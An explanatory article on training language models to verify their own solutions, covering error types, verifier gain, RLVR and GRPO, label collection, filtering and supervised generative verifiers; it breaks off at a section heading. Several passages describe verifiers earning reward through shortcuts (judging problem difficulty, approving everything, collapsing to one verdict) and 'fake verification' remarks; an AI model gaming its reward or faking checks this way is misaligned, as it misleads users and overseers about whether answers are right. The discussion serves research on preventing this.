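# Training language models to be reliable verifiers of their own solutions

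## What it means for a model to verify its own solutions

In self-verification, a language model judges whether its own solutions are correct without seeing the correct answer. People use language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and draw up plans, but a wrong solution usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A model that could tell them apart could discard its wrong solutions and try again, or at least warn the user. Models are mostly poor at this without special training, so researchers have started training them to judge their own solutions.

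*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on a word problem that shows what verifying a solution involves. Christina invites 16 friends to a party. A quarter of the guests won't come, so she needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, and each bag costs $2. How much does she spend? She needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, which cost $24. GPT-3.5 answered $18. It first subtracted the four absent friends, which left 12, and then multiplied 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags. Each multiplication is correct, but the solution discounts for the absentees twice.

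The solver is the model that writes the solution. The verifier is the model that reads the problem and the $18 solution and gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct. The correctness label is the solution's true status, here "incorrect". An automatic checker can establish it by comparing 18 with the 24 in an answer key, which the verifier never sees. The solver and verifier can be two different models or one model under two different prompts, and the second arrangement is called self-verification. Some verifiers judge only the final result, which *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls outcome verification, and others check the reasoning step by step, which it calls process verification.

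### Three things called "checking"

People mean quite different things when they say that a model "checks its work". One is a remark such as "wait" or "let me check" in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for such phrases and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases doesn't show whether the check changed anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses that found most of these remarks to be "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer.

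A separate verdict on a finished solution is easier to evaluate. The model gets the problem and the solution in a new prompt and ends its response with "correct" or "incorrect", and anyone who has the solution's correctness label can check the verdict against it.

A model can also critique its solution and then revise it. It writes down what is wrong and uses that criticism to write another solution, perhaps for several rounds. More can go wrong here, because the verdict, the criticism and the revision can each fail separately. When Huang and colleagues' prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its gift-bag answer, the model corrected the answer from $18 to $24, but its criticism was false. It treated 0.75 bags per invited guest as a mistaken assumption, although the problem states that figure. The same prompt led it to report a mistake in a correct answer to a problem about yogurt.

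### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy misleads

A verifier that accepts the $18 solution commits a false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive, and the user gets a wrong answer marked as correct. A verifier that rejects a sound derivation of $24 commits a false rejection, or false negative. This discards a good answer and, if the solver revises rejected solutions, may cause it to replace that answer with a bad one.

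Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Give it 1,000 solutions from a solver that is right 60% of the time. It accepts 540 of the 600 correct solutions and 160 of the 400 wrong ones, so 540 of the 700 accepted solutions are right, or 77%. Now give the same verifier harder problems, on which the solver is right only 20% of the time. It accepts 180 of 200 correct solutions and 320 of 800 wrong ones, and just 36% of what it accepts is right. In general, if the solver is right with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of correct and $b$ of wrong solutions, then the share of accepted solutions that are right, known as precision, is

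$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The verifier is the same in both cases, though in practice it might also get worse, since harder problems tend to be harder to judge. Its raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, falls from 78% to 66%. That drop understates how much less a user can rely on the answers it accepts. Raw accuracy in the second case would be 80% for a verifier that rejected every solution without reading it.

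*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of 500 plans for Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which misleading words replace the names of the actions. GPT-4 was 79.6% accurate, but it rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans. Rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, since 397 of them were wrong.

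Lu and colleagues therefore prefer a measure they call verifier gain, which is precision minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy improves if the solver keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the worked example, the gain is 17 points in the first case and 16 in the second, so the verifier helps about equally in both, even though an accepted answer can be trusted only in the first. Across 144 solver-verifier pairings, the predicted gain tracked the real gain from resampling, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three.

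### Is judging easier than solving?

Hopes for self-verification rest on the idea that it is easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a quantity, the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average score of solver $f$, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the same solver after its outputs are reweighted by the scores $\hat u_g$ that verifier $g$ gives them. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, reweighting means discarding the rejected outputs, and the gap is the resulting rise in accuracy, so it is closely related to verifier gain. For self-verification, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which a gap exists whenever some rule for picking one of several sampled solutions beats a single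 attempt. Majority voting is such a rule, but it doesn't judge any of the solutions, so a gap in this looser sense is weak evidence that a model can judge solutions well.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives different reasons, depending on the type of task, to expect verifying a solution to be easier than producing one. For a puzzle like Sudoku, checking a filled grid takes a few passes over it, while filling the grid may take a long search. For facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence in which any word can be wrong. For tasks that depend on taste, such as writing, many readers can recognise great prose but can't write it.

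These arguments weaken when the same model solves and verifies. To judge the gift-bag solution, a verifier has to work out what "0.75 bags per invited guest" means, and a model that misread the phrase while solving may misread it again. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the solver and verifier were different models. The verifier accepted more wrong solutions the more the solver's solutions resembled its own. Stechly and colleagues object more fundamentally that complexity theory compares algorithms for solving and checking, so the comparison may not apply to a language model if it works by something closer to approximate retrieval.

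Song and colleagues' Sudoku experiment bears on that objection. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, solved 8.8% of 288 small puzzles (4 by 4), and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, even though a 4 by 4 grid is very easy to check. Most models did gain on school mathematics, where it is less clear that checking is easier than solving. Song and colleagues guess that training text contains a lot of mathematical checking and very little Sudoku checking, though they admit they arrived at this explanation after the fact. If they are right, familiarity with a kind of check matters more than its theoretical difficulty, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models to verify.

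On trivia questions the same team found gaps below one point at every model size, as would be expected if a model either has learned a fact or hasn't. But Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When later trained on a changed answer, the models produced the new one but still accepted the old one as well. The two teams' findings are probably compatible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong candidates from outside, while Song and colleagues took them from the model's own output, and a model is presumably more likely to accept a wrong answer that it has just produced.

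### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Several early papers reported that models greatly improve their answers by criticising them. Huang and colleagues found that much of this improvement came from the experimenters using correctness labels to decide when to stop revising. They re-ran the procedure with and without labels on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

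When correct labels determined when to stop revising, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. These gains overstate the model's ability to correct itself, because a loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can never lose a right answer, and each extra round on a multiple-choice question gives the model another guess. Without labels, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%.

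Part of the decline may have come from the prompts. The default prompt for GPT-3.5 asked it to find problems, which implies that there are some. With a neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a loss of one question in a sample of 200. The evidence that self-correction does harm is therefore strong for Llama-2 but weak for the strongest model in the study. Still, no model beat its first answers under any of the prompts. Huang and colleagues also compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

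Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks where a program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. In graph colouring, linked points must get different colours. The other two tasks were Blocksworld, with ordinary names for the actions, and its Mystery version. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again given its own criticism, until it accepted a solution or reached the limit of 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 problems per task.

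| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says only right or wrong | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

False rejections caused most of the harm. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and timed out on worse ones. Blocksworld was the exception, where GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans and self-verification helped. (The published Blocksworld figures are inconsistent, since the error counts imply 88 wrong verdicts out of 500 and the stated accuracy implies 141.) The results in the last column weaken the case for critique, because fresh attempts without feedback did roughly as well as attempts that built on it, provided that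 a reliable program picked the final answer.

Later work has overturned part of this. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised the Blocksworld score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside verifier. Their prompt spelled out the conditions for each action and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time while tracking the state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, but the smaller Gemma-2 27B did not on this task. Some models can therefore usefully criticise their own plans. But planning problems state their rules in full, so a model can check a plan by following them, and Bohnet and colleagues draw this contrast with the reasoning tasks of Huang and colleagues.

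Untrained verifiers also give discouraging results on a broader set of tasks. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of unrelated models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from self-verification. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while solving, so a second pass has few errors left to catch. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most such checks have no effect. The other possible explanation is a bias towards familiar-looking reasoning. It has some support, since training for better reasoning made models in two Qwen families accept more of their own wrong solutions.

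### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Much of the training aimed at fixing this uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces several outputs for a prompt, an automatic checker gives each a reward $r$, typically 1 or 0, and the model is updated to make high-reward outputs more likely. Formally, the goal is to find weights $\theta$ that maximise $\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r]$, the average reward over outputs $o$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces for prompt $x$. Once the answer key exists, people don't need to grade anything. Chen and colleagues show how this method can train both solving and verifying. To train the solver, the prompt is the gift-bag problem and the checker rewards "24". To train the verifier, the prompt is the problem together with the $18 solution, and the checker rewards the verdict "incorrect". They also found that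 training a model to solve problems does not necessarily make it better at verifying solutions.

RLVR needs a rule for turning rewards into updates, and a common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares each output with others for the same prompt. For a group of outputs with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, output $j$ gets the advantage

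$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma},$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If two of eight outputs are right, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so each right output gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its previous value in one update. When all eight outputs are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. And when the outputs are verdicts, the average reward is simply the verifier's raw accuracy, with the weakness described above: if 90% of the solutions in the training data are correct, a verifier that approves everything already earns 0.9.

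## Collecting solutions and correctness labels

To train a verifier, researchers need many solutions whose correctness they know. They have a model attempt each problem several times, label every attempt with an automatic checker, discard some attempts, and balance the number of correct and wrong ones. A bad choice in these steps can let the verifier earn its reward without reading the solutions.

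### Sampling solutions

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a verifier for competition mathematics on solutions from a single solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Shi and Jin removed its long chain of thought so that the verifier saw only the final write-up. Chen and colleagues instead sample new solutions at every training step from the model they are training. The model makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, and they keep 128 of the resulting 1,024 solutions. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on solutions saved from a solver's own reinforcement learning, which took little extra compute. The solver and verifier started from the same base model.

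A reason to sample from the current model is that a verifier should practise on the mistakes it will have to catch, especially given the bias towards familiar-looking solutions that Lu and colleagues found. Another model's mistakes may be easy to spot for reasons that don't carry over, such as a kind of slip that the model being trained never makes. A model's mistakes also change as it improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak solvers but only 17% from strong ones. A verifier trained on errors that the solver no longer makes would probably also miss many of its current ones.

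There is less evidence that other models' solutions do harm. Chen and colleagues don't test how much their choice matters. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for software repair on attempts by both Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4. When the verifier picked the best of 32 attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share of solved tasks rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. So solutions from other models can be a useful addition, and the argument above is only against training on them alone.

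### Where the labels come from

Matching final answers against an answer key takes very little computation once the key exists. A matching program rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that three popular matching programs recognise only 78% of correct answers on one hard dataset. They miss more when the solver is stronger, apparently because only strong solvers get the problems with complicated answers right. Matching is much worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a matching program accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, though Gemini must have been wrong about some of them.

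Using a language model as the checker reduces format problems but introduces false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a matching program made 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model made 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances.

For code, labels usually come from unit tests, which take more work and compute because someone has to write them and a machine has to run every program. Their typical error is a false acceptance, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite also made many mistakes. Tests taken from real software projects can also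 be too strict. Shum and colleagues point out that some check for details that aren't in the task description.

Expert grades are the most expensive labels. Researchers need them mainly for tasks such as proofs, where there is no answer to match or test to run. Experts also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known set of human judgements on individual steps in mathematics solutions.

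Experts, unlike the cheaper methods, can notice when a solution reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a solution containing the step 9 × 5 = 50 that still ends with the correct answer, 45. Zhang ran automatic checks of arithmetic and consistency on 46,836 solutions to grade-school problems, all with correct final answers, and about 34% failed.

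That figure is a rough guide to how many had faulty reasoning. One check flags a quantity whose value changes by more than half between distant steps, which can happen in a sound solution. On the other hand, the arithmetic check passes a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it can parse are right, or if it can parse none.

Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are confusing training data for a verifier. If it rejects a solution for claiming that 9 × 5 = 50, its verdict is scored as wrong because the final answer matches the answer key. Shi and Jin avoid this contradiction by asking the verifier only whether the final answer is correct. The label then matches the question, but the verifier gets no reward for checking the reasoning.

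### Filtering, and difficulty as a shortcut

Suppose that a solver attempts three problems eight times each. It gets all eight right on problem A, five on problem B and none on problem C. A verifier might learn to tell from the wording that A is easy and C is hard. If it accepts everything on A and B and rejects everything on C, it matches 21 of the 24 labels, or 88%, without looking at a single solution. In general, if problem $i$ supplies $n_i$ solutions and a share $q_i$ of them is correct, a verifier that recognises only the problem can match a share

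$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\max(q_i,\,1-q_i)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

of the labels.

Shi and Jin drop every problem on which the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, because training on them makes the verifier optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones. Chen and colleagues keep problems on which every sample is right but drop those on which every sample is wrong, because a problem the model never solves is beyond its current ability and gives little useful signal. They also discard solutions that are malformed, overlong or lack a single final answer. For each batch, they then draw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from many problems, so that the verifier doesn't overfit to a few.

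Balancing matters in the example because A and B together supply 13 correct solutions and only three wrong ones, all from B. The balanced set contains all three wrong solutions and three of the correct ones. If the correct solutions are drawn at random, an average of about 1.8 of the three come from A.

| Data | Correct | Wrong | Best score from always giving one verdict | Best score from recognising the problem |
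|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (A, B, C) | 13 | 11 | 54% | 88% |
| Shi and Jin's filter (B) | 5 | 3 | 63% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues' filter (A, B) | 13 | 3 | 81% | 81% |
| The same after balancing | 3 | 3 | 50% | 81% on average |

Balancing removes the reward for labelling every solution correct, but the verifier can still do well by accepting solutions to A and rejecting solutions to B. Spreading the draw over problems could make this worse. If all three correct solutions came from A, the shortcut would score 100%. A real batch draws on far more than three problems, but if the solver always gets some of them right, the verifier still scores better by recognising those problems.

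Shi and Jin's filter doesn't eliminate the shortcut either. It keeps a problem with 15 correct solutions out of 16 and another with one out of 16, and a model can match 94% of their labels by recognising each problem and giving the same verdict on all its solutions. A more thorough fix is to take equal numbers of correct and wrong examples from each problem, so that recognising the problem doesn't help predict the label. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this, although its stated aim is to prevent a collapse into one verdict.

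The experiments don't show which filter is better. Shi and Jin also trained a verifier without their filter, and it fell further behind the filtered one as training went on. But their filter removed both kinds of problem at once, so the result doesn't show whether dropping the easy ones matters. Chen and colleagues don't test their filtering rules separately or explain why they keep problems the model always solves. A plausible reason is that most solutions are wrong early in training, and easy problems supply the correct ones needed for balance.

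Verifiers in general show some signs of the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A verifier that judged difficulty would produce this pattern, though correct solutions to hard problems are also harder to follow, which could also explain it. Judging difficulty can tell a user when to be wary, but it can't help them choose among solutions to the same problem, because every solution gets the same verdict.

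### Balancing correct and wrong solutions

Imbalanced labels can quickly ruin a verifier. When about 75% of Yang and colleagues' training solutions were wrong, reinforcement learning pushed the verifier towards answering "False" to everything. Balancing the two labels one to one fixed this. Yang and colleagues also restrict this stage to problems with a success rate below 60%, so that the verifier practises on correct answers that most attempts miss. That would exclude even problem B. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) describes a verifier for scientific answers that also trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, because it might otherwise rely on how common each label is.

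Pan and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a comparison run without balanced sampling. The verifier ended up rejecting almost every solution, right or wrong, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The run also used PPO, whereas their method uses GRPO, so imbalance may not fully explain the collapse.

The damage was milder when Shum and colleagues used supervised learning to train their verifier to output a score between 0 and 1. They held the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of correct to wrong solutions from 2:1 to 1:8. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, but the calibration error, which is the average gap between the score and the real frequency of correct solutions, rose from 0.080 to 0.349. Imbalance therefore did little harm to the ranking used to pick the best of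 several attempts, but it made the scores much less reliable for deciding whether to accept a single attempt. An even split was again not the best ratio, since 2:1 beat it on both measures.

Balancing the labels by sampling throws data away. An alternative is to keep all the data and give the rarer label more weight in the training loss, as *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) does for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

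### What label errors do

Suppose the checker gets a share $e$ of the labels wrong at random. A verifier receives its reward with probability $1-e$ if it gives the true verdict and $e$ if it gives the false one. The advantage of being right shrinks to $1-2e$, but stays positive until half the labels are wrong. Random errors should therefore slow training without teaching the verifier anything false. Systematic errors can teach it false verdicts. For example, if the checker rejects every correct answer written as a decimal, the verifier receives the most reward by rejecting them too, and more data only reinforces the error.

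Pan and colleagues show that a verifier can learn a good deal from imperfect labels. Instead of using an answer key, they have the model write 32 solutions to a problem and treat the most common answer as correct. The verifier then judges up to eight of the solutions with this answer, and the problem stays in the training data only if most verdicts are positive. For wrong examples, they take a solution with the rarest answer, which is probably wrong.

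In the run with Qwen3-1.7B, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 75% to 88%. Self-verification accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 55.8% to 81.2% for that model and from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons are with the untrained models, so they don't show how much better true labels would have worked. At the end of training, the Qwen3-1.7B verifier still accepted about half of the wrong majority answers, down from 78%.

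Most other experiments on label noise train solvers. They seem to disagree until one looks at the kind of noise:

- *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupts unit-test results at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, corrupting up to 15% of groups of solutions kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, while corrupting 10% of individual solutions cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the two directions of random error in code generation. With the same combined error rate, the solver reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, against 20.8% with clean labels.
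- *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the model's own wrong answers as the key, which makes the errors systematic. With half of the labels wrong, none of five newer training algorithms did better than plain GRPO.

Filtering and balancing can make label errors more common than in the raw data. Suppose a solver always gets a problem right, but the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. If these errors are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 solutions is labeled "incorrect". The problem then appears to have both correct and incorrect solutions, so it passes Shi and Jin's filter, even though every "incorrect" label is false. Gupta and Joshi report that such errors cluster within problems, so the real chance is lower.

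Balancing then makes half of the labels in the batch "incorrect". Gupta and Joshi cite one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. At that rate, about 19% of the labels in a balanced batch would be wrong, even if every "correct" label were right. Rechecking the rejected solutions may therefore be worth the effort. In the only such comparison they list, correcting false rejections raised a solver's accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

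## Supervised training, from scoring layers to generative verifiers

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers mostly trained verifiers by supervised learning, which adjusts a model's weights until its output matches labelled examples. Current methods still sample many solutions per problem, use the wrong ones in training, and usually have the verifier give its verdict as ordinary text. The biggest change is in how the verifier learns to reason towards a verdict. In 2024 it learned by imitating written critiques, which turned out to have clear limits as a training method.

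### A score from a small extra layer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and a simple method for judging solutions to them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training set for only two passes, because its solutions became too similar with longer training. They then sampled 100 solutions from this solver for each of about 7,500 problems and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct.

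The verifier started as a copy of the solver. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Cobbe and colleagues set one token aside and used its logit $z_t$, after the $t$-th token of the solution, to predict correctness:

$$s_t=g\,z_t+b.$$

The gain $g$ and bias $b$ are the only new parameters. With $c=1$ for a correct solution and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the full loss is

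$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-c)^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}},$$

where $T$ is the solution's length and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, here on the solutions that people wrote for the training set. The two terms have equal weight. Adding the second made the verifier better at judging, presumably because it helped the model understand the solutions. Scoring after every token also worked better in the end than scoring only the finished solution, although it learned more slowly at first.

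To answer a new problem, the solver generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Using this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. According to OpenAI's announcement, its system scored 55%, nearly twice as high as a fine-tuned GPT-3, on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

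Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size, but the two approaches don't use equal amounts of computation. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, even before any solutions are judged.

The verifier also probably did not check the solutions very thoroughly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Accuracy rose as the solver wrote more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

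### Learning from pairs

Some self-training methods fine-tuned a solver on its own correct solutions and discarded the incorrect ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) kept the incorrect ones to help train a verifier. It used Llama 2 and Code Llama models and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current solver wrote 16 solutions per problem. The correct solutions went into the solver's training data, and all the solutions went into the verifier's.

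The verifier learned from pairs made up of a correct solution $y^+$ and a wrong solution $y^-$ to the same problem $x$. Its loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training models on pairs of better and worse responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{V(y^+\mid x)}{G(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{V(y^-\mid x)}{G(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

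Here $V(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier generates solution $y$, $G(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the fine-tuned solver it started from, $\beta$ controls how close the verifier stays to that solver, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the verifier raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the wrong one. Hosseini and colleagues chose among new solutions by taking the one with the highest $V(y\mid x)$, so this verifier never outputs a verdict.

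Pairing removes the difficulty shortcut, but the loss only trains the scores to rank solutions to the same problem. Scores for different problems need not be comparable, so there is no obvious threshold for accepting a single solution.

V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and by 4 to 12 in code. Some of its margin over self-training comes from choosing among 64 solutions, while the self-trained solvers gave only one. In a fairer comparison, three rounds of 16 samples beat a single round of 48. This supports collecting solutions from the solver as it improves, which Chen and colleagues now do at every training step. However, a fourth round on the MBPP programming problems added only 0.3 points.

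Scoring a solution by its probability has less consistent support. Hosseini and colleagues found that it beat a scoring layer, but they trained only a small set of added weights. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score using the same data and starting models, and found that probability-based scores depend more on the exact words of a response. Training that raises the score of one response can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Scoring layers were therefore more robust when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the responses. But probability-based scores did as well or better when they moved from general instructions to mathematics and code.

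V-STaR's verifier also got worse at solving problems after a small number of updates, while its ranking of solutions improved. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge in this way without learning to solve. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. It picked the valid route from 99.3% of unseen pairs but couldn't produce a single valid route.

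### The verdict as a word

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did away with the scoring layer and let the model answer in words. The simplest version reads the problem $x$, the solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to continue with the right word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^+,I)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^-)}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{No}\mid x,y^-,I)\big].$$

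If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for a correct solution, that example adds $-\log 0.8\approx0.22$ to the loss. If it gives "No" a probability of only 0.2 for a wrong solution, the example adds 1.61. The verifier's score for a new solution is $p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I)$, a measure of its confidence that can rank solutions that would all get the same one-word verdict.

This is very close to a scoring layer, which also turns a single token's logit into a score, so it is unsurprising that the two performed about equally. The generative version did slightly better on some tasks, and both did better than verifiers trained with DPO.

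The real advantage of answering in words is that the verifier can write other words first. In the reasoning version, it writes a critique $v$ of the solution before it answers the question. The loss then covers every token of the critique as well as the verdict. Because the model samples its critiques, it can write $K$ different ones for the same solution and average the resulting scores:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i,I).$$

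Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. They usually set $K$ to 32.

Suppose a verifier has to choose between two solutions to the gift-bag problem. One counts the absent guests twice and gets 18, and the other gets 24. The scores below are invented, and $K$ is 5.

| Solution | Direct score | Scores after each of five critiques | Average |
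|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.96, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 24 (correct) | 0.65 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.77 |

The direct verdict is "Yes" for both solutions, and the wrong one scores higher. Four of the five critiques of the wrong solution identify the double discount, while the third repeats the solver's misreading of the problem. When the scores are averaged over the critiques, the verifier rejects 18 and accepts 24. If it had written only the third critique of each solution, it would have chosen 18 with high confidence. Averaging helps here because most of the critiques are right, but it wouldn't help if the verifier misread the problem nearly every time.

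Zhang and colleagues give a real example in which a reasoning verifier disagrees with a scoring layer. The problem is to find what percentage of her time Carol spent editing a song, if she spent 4 hours writing it, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12% instead of the correct 20%. The scoring layer gave this solution 0.84, while the reasoning verifier's average score over its critiques was 0.25.

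### Writing the critiques

To train the reasoning version, Zhang and colleagues needed many critiques. A program could write flawless ones for two simple tasks: sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list. For GSM8K, they used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the critiques.

Zhang and colleagues had Gemini check each solution and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. A critic that guesses is right half the time, so many worthless critiques would pass this filter alone. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution with the correct final answer. Gemini could then look for where the two solutions diverged, which is easier than finding a mistake unaided. The verifier never saw the reference in training or in use.

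They kept only critiques whose verdict matched the correctness label. They also dropped a solution if at least half of its critiques disagreed with the label, because the label itself might be wrong.

Verifiers trained on critiques made with a reference were significantly better than those trained on critiques made without one. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this keeps the verifier from learning the errors of any one critique.

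### Results, and transfer to harder mathematics

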